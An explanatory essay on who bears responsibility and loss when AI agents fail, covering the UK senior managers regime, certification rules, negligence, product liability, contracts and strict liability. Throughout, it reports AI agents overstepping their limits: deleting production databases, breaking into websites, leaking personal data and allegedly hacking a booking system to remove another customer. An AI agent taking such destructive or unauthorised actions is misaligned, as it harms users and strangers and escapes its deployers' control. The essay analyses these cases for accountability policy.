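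The rule did not prevent the loss or lead to any punishment for the person it named. But it let the SEC penalise the company for poor controls without proving that anyone meant harm. It also gave other brokers a detailed account of what to fix, although it didn't end such failures. Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders one morning in August 2013 and later paid $7 million for breaking the same rule.

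The SEC has since charged a chief executive with breaching the certification requirement, the first such charge, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Settles Charges against Broker-Dealer Personnel for Violating Market Structure Rules*. The executive had signed the certificate without being familiar with the rule, knowing who at the firm was responsible for complying with it, or asking about the annual review. This is a low standard, since a chief executive could avoid all three mistakes with little effort and still have an unsafe trading system.

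A certificate for AI agents would be more useful if the executive stated the most that each agent can pay out or delete before something outside the agent stops it, and named the person who last tested that limit. For the billing agent, the company would have discovered that there was no such limit, because Helen Marsh had capped each refund at $100 but not the total.

### Airlines, drug companies and self-driving cars

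Other industries name different people.

| Regime | Who is named | Duties beforehand | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, in Britain and the EU | An accountable manager at each airline | Ensure that the airline can pay for its operations and carry them out to the required standard; maintain its safety management system | The regulator can restrict, suspend or revoke the airline's certificate, or stop accepting the manager |
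| Drug safety, in the EU | A qualified person for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of side effects | Maintain the system that collects and assesses reports; be available to regulators at all times | The main financial penalties fall on the company |
| Self-driving cars, in Britain | An authorised self-driving entity, which is a company | Satisfy the government that the car drives itself safely and legally, and keep it that way | Fines, orders to put things right, and suspension or loss of authorisation |

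The aviation rule requires the accountable manager to control money. An airline can't give the job to a safety officer who has to ask someone else to pay for repairs. This avoids the most common weakness of ownership inside companies, which is that the owner lacks authority. At most airlines, the accountable manager is the chief executive or someone close to that level.

Drug companies have had more trouble getting information to the person responsible. In 2012 the European Medicines Agency announced that Roche had failed to assess about 80,000 reports from an American patient support programme for possible side effects. The reports included 15,161 deaths, though many of these patients were seriously ill and the drugs may not have been the cause. European law already required Roche to have a qualified person, but that person could not assess reports that never entered the safety system. A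 risk owner would likewise be unable to assess agents missing from the company's inventory.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility from the driver to a company, the authorised entity. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. That person keeps other duties, such as insuring the car, and must take over if the car signals them to and gives them enough time. If the car jumps a red light, the government deals with the authorised entity. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information, and senior managers can be guilty as well as the company.

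The immunity would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, because Uber's test car needed a person to watch the road, but that need would also have prevented the car from being authorised. The Act therefore discourages companies from selling a car as self-driving while relying on a bored human to catch its mistakes. Most AI agents have no equivalent rule, so a company can advertise its agent as autonomous and then blame the user for not supervising it. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

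### Whether naming people changes what they do

The regulators' own evidence is encouraging but weak. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reported that about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour, but few firms would tell their regulator that it hadn't. A 2019 FCA review of banks found that senior managers generally understood that they were accountable, but firms often could not explain what misconduct would look like in their own business.

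Enforcement figures are just as hard to interpret. Regulators have fined only a handful of senior managers under the regime since 2016, and Abarca's is the best-known case about technology. So few fines could mean that the threat of punishment works, or that managers have learned they are unlikely to be punished. As with a pilot that turns up no problems, a low count of failures is reassuring only if someone looked hard for them.

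The regime's effect on risk-taking is difficult to measure because the regime applied to every British bank on the same day, so researchers can't compare banks that had it with similar British banks that didn't. Other reforms, including new rules on bonuses, arrived at about the same time, so even a clear fall in risk after 2016 would have several possible explanations.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) is better designed. It compares banks in nineteenth-century New England whose managers married before and after changes in marriage law. Before the changes, a banker's creditors could pursue the property his wife had brought to the marriage. A banker who married afterwards had less to lose if his bank failed. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, were more likely to break lending rules, and lost more capital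 and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest where the wife had brought more wealth.

This is good evidence that bankers take fewer risks when they have more of their own money to lose. It is only indirect evidence about the Senior Managers Regime, which threatens managers with a fine and a ban rather than the loss of their family's property, and only if they behaved unreasonably. The banks were also small enough for a manager to know most of the borrowers, whereas an operations chief with thousands of agents can fear a disaster and still not know where it will come from.

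The evidence on certificates is less clear. In 2002 the SEC ordered the top executives of large American companies to swear that their companies' accounts were correct. Beverly Hirtle (2006) found that large bank holding companies' shares rose when their executives certified. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues (2007) looked across industries and found no significant share price reaction. Share prices reflect what investors thought of the certificates and don't measure whether anyone prepared the accounts more carefully.

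In experiments by Skitka and colleagues, accountability reduced errors only when people were accountable for the right thing, which is a likely reason for the mixed results. Knight's reviewers, for example, produced the list of working controls they were accountable for having.

### What British regulators expect for AI agents

In Britain, the senior manager responsible for a part of the business is also responsible for the AI agents used there, and no rule creates a separate senior manager role for AI. UKTN's *Landmark review of AI in finance presents warning of risk* (2026) quotes Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, as saying that the regulator's approach to AI relies partly on the senior managers regime.

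In January 2026, the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) recommended practical guidance on several points, including, in Addleshaw Goddard's summary, how much assurance senior managers need about AI that might cause harm. In responses published in April, the regulators pointed out that the FCA had explained in 2024 how the regime applies to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). By April, the FCA had also promised to publish examples of good and poor practice.

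In his July report, Mills gave the most useful account of where the regime may struggle. He described five roles a person can have as AI takes on more of the work.

| Human role | What the AI does | How well the regime works, according to Mills |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Effectively |
| Collaborator | Works alongside the person | Effectively |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Effectively, if the person really challenges the advice |
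| Approver | Prepares an action for the person to authorise | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| Observer | Acts within limits while the person monitors results | Accountability is clear, but meaningful control is hard to demonstrate |

The manager who oversees the billing agent must approve its data deletions but only observes its refunds. The regime therefore suits the deletions better than the refunds. A regulator could immediately identify who was responsible for the refunds, but would find it harder to establish whether that manager could have done anything about them.

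No firm that responded to Mills wanted to replace the regime's model of accountability. Many wanted to know what would count as reasonable steps for more autonomous systems, and he recommended that the FCA clarify this. He also gave a good argument for keeping individuals accountable during a race to adopt AI. A firm that puts growth above everything else can treat fines as a business expense, but managers find it harder to dismiss damage to their own careers.

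The FCA published its examples in October in *AI in financial services* (2026). Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to take responsibility for the risks of AI in their areas from the design stage. They don't have to be technical experts, but they must understand enough to challenge the people who are. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA also encourages firms to keep inventories of their agents and warns that human review can create false comfort. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) notes that some firms had added governance only after deployment, which left gaps in accountability and no clear way to escalate problems.

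The FCA also expects firms' incident reports to cover serious AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). These reports could be valuable because near misses happen often enough to learn from. One bank might see a particular warning sign once in ten years, but a regulator receiving reports from hundreds of banks would see it much sooner.

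But the examples create no new requirements and leave each firm to decide what is proportionate, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, objects in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the guidance does little to clarify what regulators expect. He has a point, because "enough understanding to challenge" could mean an hour's briefing or a month of testing. The FCA's reason for avoiding detail is also sound, since a checklist written for this year's agents might be obsolete by the time a case reached a tribunal. The FCA could instead publish worked cases, with the manager's decisions and its verdict on each.

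The regime also covers only the financial industry. If a bank rents a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, the bank's own manager is answerable to the FCA for how the bank uses it, but nobody at the developer becomes a senior manager under the regime. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who should be responsible for addressing AI risks. They gave the most responsibility to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The survey covered risks of every kind, most of them far broader than a run of bad refunds, but a law that reaches only the deployer's managers leaves out the people who know most about the model.

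### American frontier AI laws

The American states that regulate the most advanced developers mostly hold companies responsible. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the attorney general can seek penalties from the company of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large developers from January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws seems to create a post like the British senior manager, who has a personal duty to take reasonable steps and faces a personal penalty for failing to.

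California came close to making a named person answerable by law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers to designate senior staff to ensure compliance with the safety plan. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, much as the market access rule requires for brokers. Under SB 53, developers must describe their internal governance but can decide who is in charge. Developers that sign the EU Code also assign responsibility to executives, but they do so voluntarily.

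These state laws would not have helped PocketOS's customers, because they concern catastrophic risks from a few very large developers. Outside regulated industries, a company that gives an agent access to its production database generally has no legal duty to name a responsible person.

### Objections to naming one person

The objection that a named manager will become a scapegoat is strongest when the company writes the job description. It could make a manager with a senior title but no budget responsible for agents, then blame that manager when something goes wrong. The reasonable steps test offers some protection, because the regulator has to consider what the manager could have done. Aviation's requirement that the accountable manager control the money is better, because it prevents this situation instead of excusing the manager afterward. Regulators should also never spare the company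 because they have punished the manager. At TSB they fined both, and the bank's fine was nearly 600 times Abarca's.

Naming an executive at least moves the blame upwards. Otherwise, the result is often a prosecution of someone like Vasquez, or an inquiry into the clerk whose name is on the session, rather than a fair inquiry into the whole system.

Critics of the paperwork can cite Knight, which had a review and a certificate but no working limit. The British government accepts that the Senior Managers Regime has become too burdensome in places, and *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* sets out changes meant to make it more proportionate without weakening accountability. For example, under the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026), a firm covering an unexpected vacancy has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, whereas before it had to apply and receive approval within that time.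 The person can do the job until the regulator decides, subject to the conduct rules for senior managers. Firms therefore no longer depend on the regulator's speed to meet the deadline, and the person doing the job is still accountable. The paperwork worth keeping is whatever would change a decision, such as a tested limit on losses or a written warning that someone has to answer.

Personal penalties might also make managers too cautious. Even with its safeguards, the billing agent has an 11% chance of at least one disaster in a year. If any disaster would end Reilly's career, he might sensibly refuse to sign, and the company would lose a worthwhile agent. The law can reduce this problem by punishing poor decisions rather than bad luck, as the reasonable steps test tries to do. But ignored emails can look like warnings after a disaster, so the test works only if managers believe regulators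 will still apply it that way.

Firms told Mills that clearer guidance would make them more confident about adopting autonomous AI, which suggests that uncertainty about personal liability is holding some of them back. However, Koudijs and colleagues found no evidence that reducing bankers' liability increased local investment. In that case, the extra risk seems to have brought losses without much benefit to the surrounding economy.

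The hardest objection is that no one person can understand a modern AI system. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi reply in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime has never required senior managers to perform every activity themselves. A bank's finance chief doesn't check every payment. Similarly, Abarca wasn't expected to read SABIS's code, but to find out whether the people who could read it had good grounds for saying it was ready.

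That reply works less well for agents, because sometimes the experts don't know either. Nobody at the billing company could have told Reilly why the agent paid the customers after noticing that most of them had not lost service, and no affordable test would have shown how often it would do something similar. The engineers could have told him what the agent could reach, how much it could pay out, and whether anyone had restored the database from a copy the agent couldn't reach. A manager can understand those answers without understanding the model. If the engineers can't supply them, the reasonable step is for the manager to refuse permission.

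## How the law divides the loss among developer, deployer and user

A regulator can fine a bank or ban its operations chief after a failure, but the people who lost money usually have to claim it back themselves. They have four main ways to do this. The details differ between countries, and courts have decided very few cases about AI agents, so this table gives only the general pattern.

| Route | What the victim must prove | Who usually pays | If nobody predicted the event |
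|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone who owed the victim reasonable care didn't take it, and this caused the loss | Whoever was careless | The victim can still win if the general kind of harm was foreseeable |
| Employer-like liability | The agent did something on the job that would be a legal wrong if an employee did it | The deployer | It makes little difference, but courts have not clearly extended this rule to AI |
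| Product liability | A defect in the product caused the harm | The manufacturer, which may be the developer or the toolmaker | It often makes little difference, though some countries excuse defects that nobody could have discovered |
| Contract | The other party broke a promise | The party that broke it, up to any limit in the contract | It depends on the wording |

### Negligence and the Hand formula

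The hard part of a negligence case is often deciding how much care is reasonable. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known answer in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and Hand had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if

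B < P × L

Before the company added any safeguards, the billing agent was expected to cause 1.2 disasters a year. If the $5 million loss from each one fell on customers, their expected loss would be $6 million a year. If requiring a person to confirm risky actions cost $200,000 a year and prevented 90% of that loss, it would save $5.4 million a year. That is 27 times the cost, so the company plainly owes its customers this precaution.

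The formula applies to each extra precaution separately. With the confirmation step in place, $600,000 of expected loss remains each year. If a second check cost $1 million and halved that loss, the company would be spending $1 million to save $300,000, so under the formula it could skip the check without being negligent. If a disaster then happened, its customers would bear the loss unless they had another way to recover it.

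Someone still has to estimate P, and the clean pilot can't show that it is zero. By the rule of three, the pilot rules out only failure rates above 1 in 6,667. A manager who nevertheless took P to be zero would see the confirmation step, at $200,000 a year, as a waste of money. But the step is worth its cost at any failure rate above 1 in 27 million. To show that the agent's rate was below that, the company would need 81 million clean tasks, which would take more than 67 years.

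A court can reject the manager's estimate of zero and consider what a reasonable company would have believed. Such a company would have heard about Replit and PocketOS. Judges and juries can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the risk, because a disaster that has just happened seems more likely than it was. A dated record of an estimate and the evidence for it, like the one Tom Reilly signed, helps guard against both errors.

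Showing that other companies skip the same precaution isn't a complete defence. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs had them at the time. Similarly, a deployer that turns off permission prompts can't defend itself just by showing that many others do too.

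An American court may soon have to judge a developer's precautions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) describes a case that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November, after incidents that included the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The plaintiff is the state rather than Hugging Face, but a ruling on what monitoring was adequate would also help private claimants.

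### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Negligence covers only foreseeable harm, but courts generally require only that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. So deployers generally aren't excused just because nobody could have predicted the exact command an agent ran, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

The standard British example is *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963). Workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. He won because a child could be expected to burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have expected an explosion. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), by contrast, a ship spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and sparks from welding set it alight. The ship's charterers were not liable for the fire, because they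 could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf but could not reasonably have known that it would burn on water.

A case can therefore depend on how broadly the court describes the harm. Few people would have predicted the exact deletion at PocketOS, but many would have predicted that an agent near a production system might destroy data. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made unauthorised, irreversible actions something a deployer ought to know about, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. That seems right for deletions and break-ins but less convincing for a kind of harm that no agent has caused before. The first victim of such a harm may have no claim in negligence, and this is roughly where the law still leaves Matthias's responsibility gap.

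A foreseeable event can also be too unlikely to require a precaution. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside a Manchester ground. Balls had reached the road only about six times in 30 years, and the club did not have to pay. A deployer could make the same argument about a one-in-a-million risk, but that figure is for a single task, whereas the club's covered decades of play. Over a year, the agent's chance of at least one disaster is about 70%. Anyone who cites a tiny probability in court should also have to state how often the agent takes the risk.

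The biggest obstacle for victims of AI agents may be that American and English courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, unless the victim had a special relationship with the defendant. The drivers whose bookings disappeared suffered no injury or property damage, so they would probably have lost a negligence claim against Anthropic or Railway, however careless either company had been.

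### Blaming the chatbot

Jake Moffatt was a customer of the defendant, Air Canada. After their grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused a refund.

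In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated inaccurate information from the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently gave inaccurate information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

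Moffatt v. Air Canada is a small-claims decision from British Columbia that doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot's bad advice rather than an action taken through tools. But it should encourage claimants who can't explain how a model works, because the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care even though the airline told him nothing about what kind of chatbot it used and he did not examine how the mistake arose.

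California has since banned Air Canada's argument. The governor signed AB 316 in October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so a developer and a deployer can still blame each other.

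The new law probably changes very little. A legislative analysis, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), cites Air Canada as a defendant that tried the defence but mentions none that succeeded. The victim still has to prove negligence or some other ground for liability. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about the AI, and legislators amended it to protect such evidence. As a result, a company that can't blame the AI can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen what the AI would do, and the court will have to decide how broadly to describe the harm.

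### Treating an agent like an employee

If a delivery driver carelessly runs someone over while making deliveries, the employer has to pay, even if it chose, trained and supervised the driver perfectly. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The victim must prove that the employee committed a legal wrong in the course of the job, but needn't prove that the employer did anything wrong or could have predicted what the employee did.

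That would suit AI agents well, but the rule doesn't apply to them directly, because an agent isn't a legal person and so can't commit a legal wrong that its deployer then has to pay for. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, proposed an alternative in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Since AI systems don't have intentions as people do, the law would judge what the systems do by objective standards and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should owe less care because they used software in place of a human agent.

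In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number but handed over the email containing it. A secretary who did the same would be careless, so under the proposal, the person whose number it was could bring a claim against Jarvis's owner without any evidence about the model. Comparing an agent to a person is harder when no person could have done the job. If an agent checks a million records in an hour and misreads ten, a court can't easily say how many a careful human would have misread.

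Employers aren't liable for everything their staff do. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court decided that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable when an employee leaked the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal grudge. A company that deploys an AI agent is unlikely to have this defence. The agent at PocketOS deleted the volume while trying to finish its work, and the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare website was looking for the statistics it had been told to find.

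The closest American ruling, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), lets a claim against a software supplier go ahead without excusing the companies that used the software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened candidates with Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. A judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed him to sue Workday as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and the employers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to Workday. The judge found nothing in those laws that treats delegation to software differently from delegation to a person.

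She also put a hypothetical to Workday's lawyer. A supplier sells a tool that it knows will reject graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know. The employers haven't discriminated intentionally, so it seems nobody is liable unless the supplier can be liable as their agent.

The ruling depends on the wording of discrimination laws, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic would have to pay for a deleted database. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do and says its customers keep full control of hiring, according to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*. The case continues. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that in June 2026 the court rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to have claims dismissed.

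### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

Product liability lets a victim claim from the manufacturer of a defective product. The most important recent American case about automation is *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

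The claimants argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot in conditions it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. According to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, they also argued that Tesla's marketing gave a false impression of safety. A pre-trial order from the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) cites Elon Musk's prediction, two days before the crash, that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

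In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School. It didn't matter that nobody at Tesla had foreseen a dropped phone, because drivers who stop paying attention are an obvious danger in a car that steers itself.

Insurance Journal (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $42.6 million. Tesla owes 33% of the total of about $129 million because a defendant in Florida normally pays only for its own share of the fault. Tesla also has to pay $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the claimants.

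A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, but Tesla has appealed. In November it argued that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Tesla also argued in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation awarded against a defendant, which would be about $128 million. Business groups say the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). Lawyers who represent victims reply in a brief that such verdicts encourage companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

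If the verdict stands, a supplier will find it harder to put the whole loss on the person who should have been watching. Anysphere, for example, could face a similar argument about the guardrails that Crane says it advertised. But Autopilot caused a death, while most failures of coding and billing agents cause purely financial losses, which American product liability and negligence law usually don't cover.

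### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. Europe has had such a rule since 1985, mainly for physical goods. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces it for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rule, although Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial update may bring them under the new one.

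The Directive treats software as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that companies that sell a product under their own brand, or substantially modify it, can also be liable. A company that puts its name on an agent built with somebody else's model should therefore expect claims. It will remain responsible for defects that come from later updates, because a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

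Victims must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. This would be very hard to prove about an AI agent if the supplier kept all the records, so a court can order the supplier to disclose evidence once the victim has made a plausible case. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, in several situations:

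- The supplier fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, and the victim has shown that a defect or causal link is likely.

The supplier can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but they suit rare failures well. If an agent deletes a family's photographs when someone asked it to rename them, the supplier can't defend itself by showing that the agent had renamed the previous million correctly.

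Some countries have a development risk defence, which excuses a manufacturer if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect. In August, Inside Privacy listed nine countries that had chosen to keep this defence, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft law left it out. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a company can't use it just because its own tests were clean. Forecasting methods like those of Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues may weaken the defence, since they can estimate the rate of failures that ordinary tests miss.

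If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. This protects victims better than Florida's rule, under which they lose part of their compensation if one defendant can't pay.

Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had passed their national laws by August, but Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson. Britain may follow the EU. Legal 500 reports that the Law Commission proposed in October to treat software and AI systems as products, and expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

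### Whether PocketOS could use the Directive

PocketOS couldn't have claimed under the Directive even if it had been a European company and had lost its data after the deadline. According to the European Parliament's summary, only natural persons can claim, which excludes companies. Claims for lost data also exclude data used for professional purposes, such as the business records PocketOS lost. The Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss either, so PocketOS couldn't have recovered the cost of the weekend's disruption.

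The drivers who arrived to find no booking are natural persons, but they too suffered only inconvenience and perhaps some expense. The Directive doesn't cover discrimination, so it wouldn't help Mobley, and it doesn't cover invasions of privacy like the one in the Jarvis example. The family with the deleted photographs could claim. The Directive is therefore an improvement for consumers, but it would cover very few of the agent failures that have made the news, because in most of them businesses lost data or money.

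### Caps and indemnities

A business that loses data usually has to rely on its contract with the supplier. It must prove that the supplier broke a promise and that this caused the loss. If the supplier promised that its agent would never delete anything without approval, an unapproved deletion breaks the contract even if nobody could have predicted it. If the supplier promised only reasonable skill and care, the business must prove something like negligence.

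Software suppliers rarely accept unlimited liability. Their contracts often cap it at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and many exclude lost profits and lost data. Suppose the billing company pays the developer 20 cents per task, or $240,000 a year, and the agent destroys a $5 million database. Under such a cap, even if the company proves the developer broke the contract, it recovers at most $240,000 and bears at least $4.76 million of the loss. If the contract also excludes lost data, the company may recover nothing.

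An indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses, can shift more of the loss to the deployer. If the billing company has promised to indemnify the developer against claims over its use of the model, and one of its customers wins $1 million from the developer, the developer can demand reimbursement from the billing company. A law that makes the developer pay the victim may therefore still leave the deployer with the loss.

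Deployers can also leave losses with their own customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan does this with losses from its AI agent. The report adds that the Directive makes companies that sell agents under their own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

There is a decent argument for putting most of the loss on the deployer. The developer doesn't know whether its model will be used on a test database or a hospital's records, and at 20 cents a task it can't insure every customer. The deployer decides what the agent can reach and whether to keep a separate backup, and Crane could have done more about both.

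But caps also weaken the developer's reasons to fix its model. Suppose it could prevent nine in ten disasters at the billing company for $500,000 a year. The fix would save $5.4 million in expected losses, but the cap limits the developer's own savings to $240,000 at most. The developer would still make the fix if enough customers would pay for a safer model. But most customers can't tell which model is safer, because both would probably pass a 20,000-task pilot.

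A large deployer can negotiate a higher liability cap for deletions and security breaches, or require the supplier to hold every destructive command for approval, but a small one like PocketOS generally has to accept the standard terms. Courts in many countries won't enforce a cap in extreme cases, such as deliberate wrongdoing, and a manufacturer can't use a contract to escape its liability to a victim under the Directive. A contract also doesn't normally bind people who never agreed to it.

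### Strict liability or negligence

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a user who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class in Australia. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. Under negligence, the person removed would have to show that the user, the developer or another company had been careless. Under strict liability, carelessness wouldn't matter, but the law would still have to specify which of them pays.

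Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence in how a company tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system, which is difficult while nobody agrees on what reasonable practice is. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

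Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, is less worried about proof. She argues that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. The same reasoning would work for an agent that hacks a booking system to get someone into an exercise class, but less well for one that makes a wrong payment a careful clerk might also have made. Lior thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy the models if their choices contributed to the harm.

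The best economic argument for strict liability is that it makes a company pay for the losses that remain after it has taken due care. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the economist Steven Shavell, makes this argument. Even with the confirmation step, the billing agent causes customers an expected $600,000 of losses a year. Suppose a similar agent saves its company only 50 cents a task, or $600,000 a year. The company gains $400,000 a year after paying for the step, so under negligence it will keep running the agent, even though the customers' losses exceed that gain by $200,000. Under strict liability it would also have to pay for those losses, so it would switch the agent off.

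Strict liability also gives the company a reason to find out how often its agent fails. Under negligence, the victim and the court have to work out afterwards whether the expected loss (P × L) was larger than the burden of preventing it (B), and the company has most of the evidence.

Blycha and colleagues object that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They first want a registration system that ties each agent to a legal person. The objection has some force, because a company can't price a one-in-a-million risk that it can't measure, and a $5 million bill won't deter a firm too small to pay it. But if a company can run an agent profitably only by not paying for the damage, its customers or strangers are subsidising it.

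Strict liability makes most sense for people like the one who lost a place in the fitness class, who couldn't have protected themselves and never agreed to a liability cap. It is harder to justify for a business customer that controls the agent's permissions and backups. A customer that knew the supplier would pay for any deletion would have less reason to keep a spare copy. A strict rule could reduce that problem by lowering the payment when the victim was careless.

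An Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 lets people harmed by an AI system obtain evidence, benefit from a presumption of causation that the defendant may rebut, and claim directly from the defendant's liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. The European Commission proposed making fault easier to prove across the EU but withdrew the plan in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament have split over whether to bring AI liability rules back. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," one Green member said. The comparison is fair for a consumer whose agent misbehaves at home, but it is less useful for dividing a company's loss, because the damage a faulty agent can do, unlike the danger from a faulty charger, depends largely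 on what its deployer has connected it to.

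## When the loss is larger than anyone can pay

A court can order a company to pay for what its agent did, but it can't collect money the company doesn't have. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay everything it owes its victims. The victims bear the rest of the loss. The company also has too little reason to be careful beforehand, because it can't lose more than it owns.

### A firm with $20 million

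Shavell pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident exactly like one that causes $30,000 of harm.

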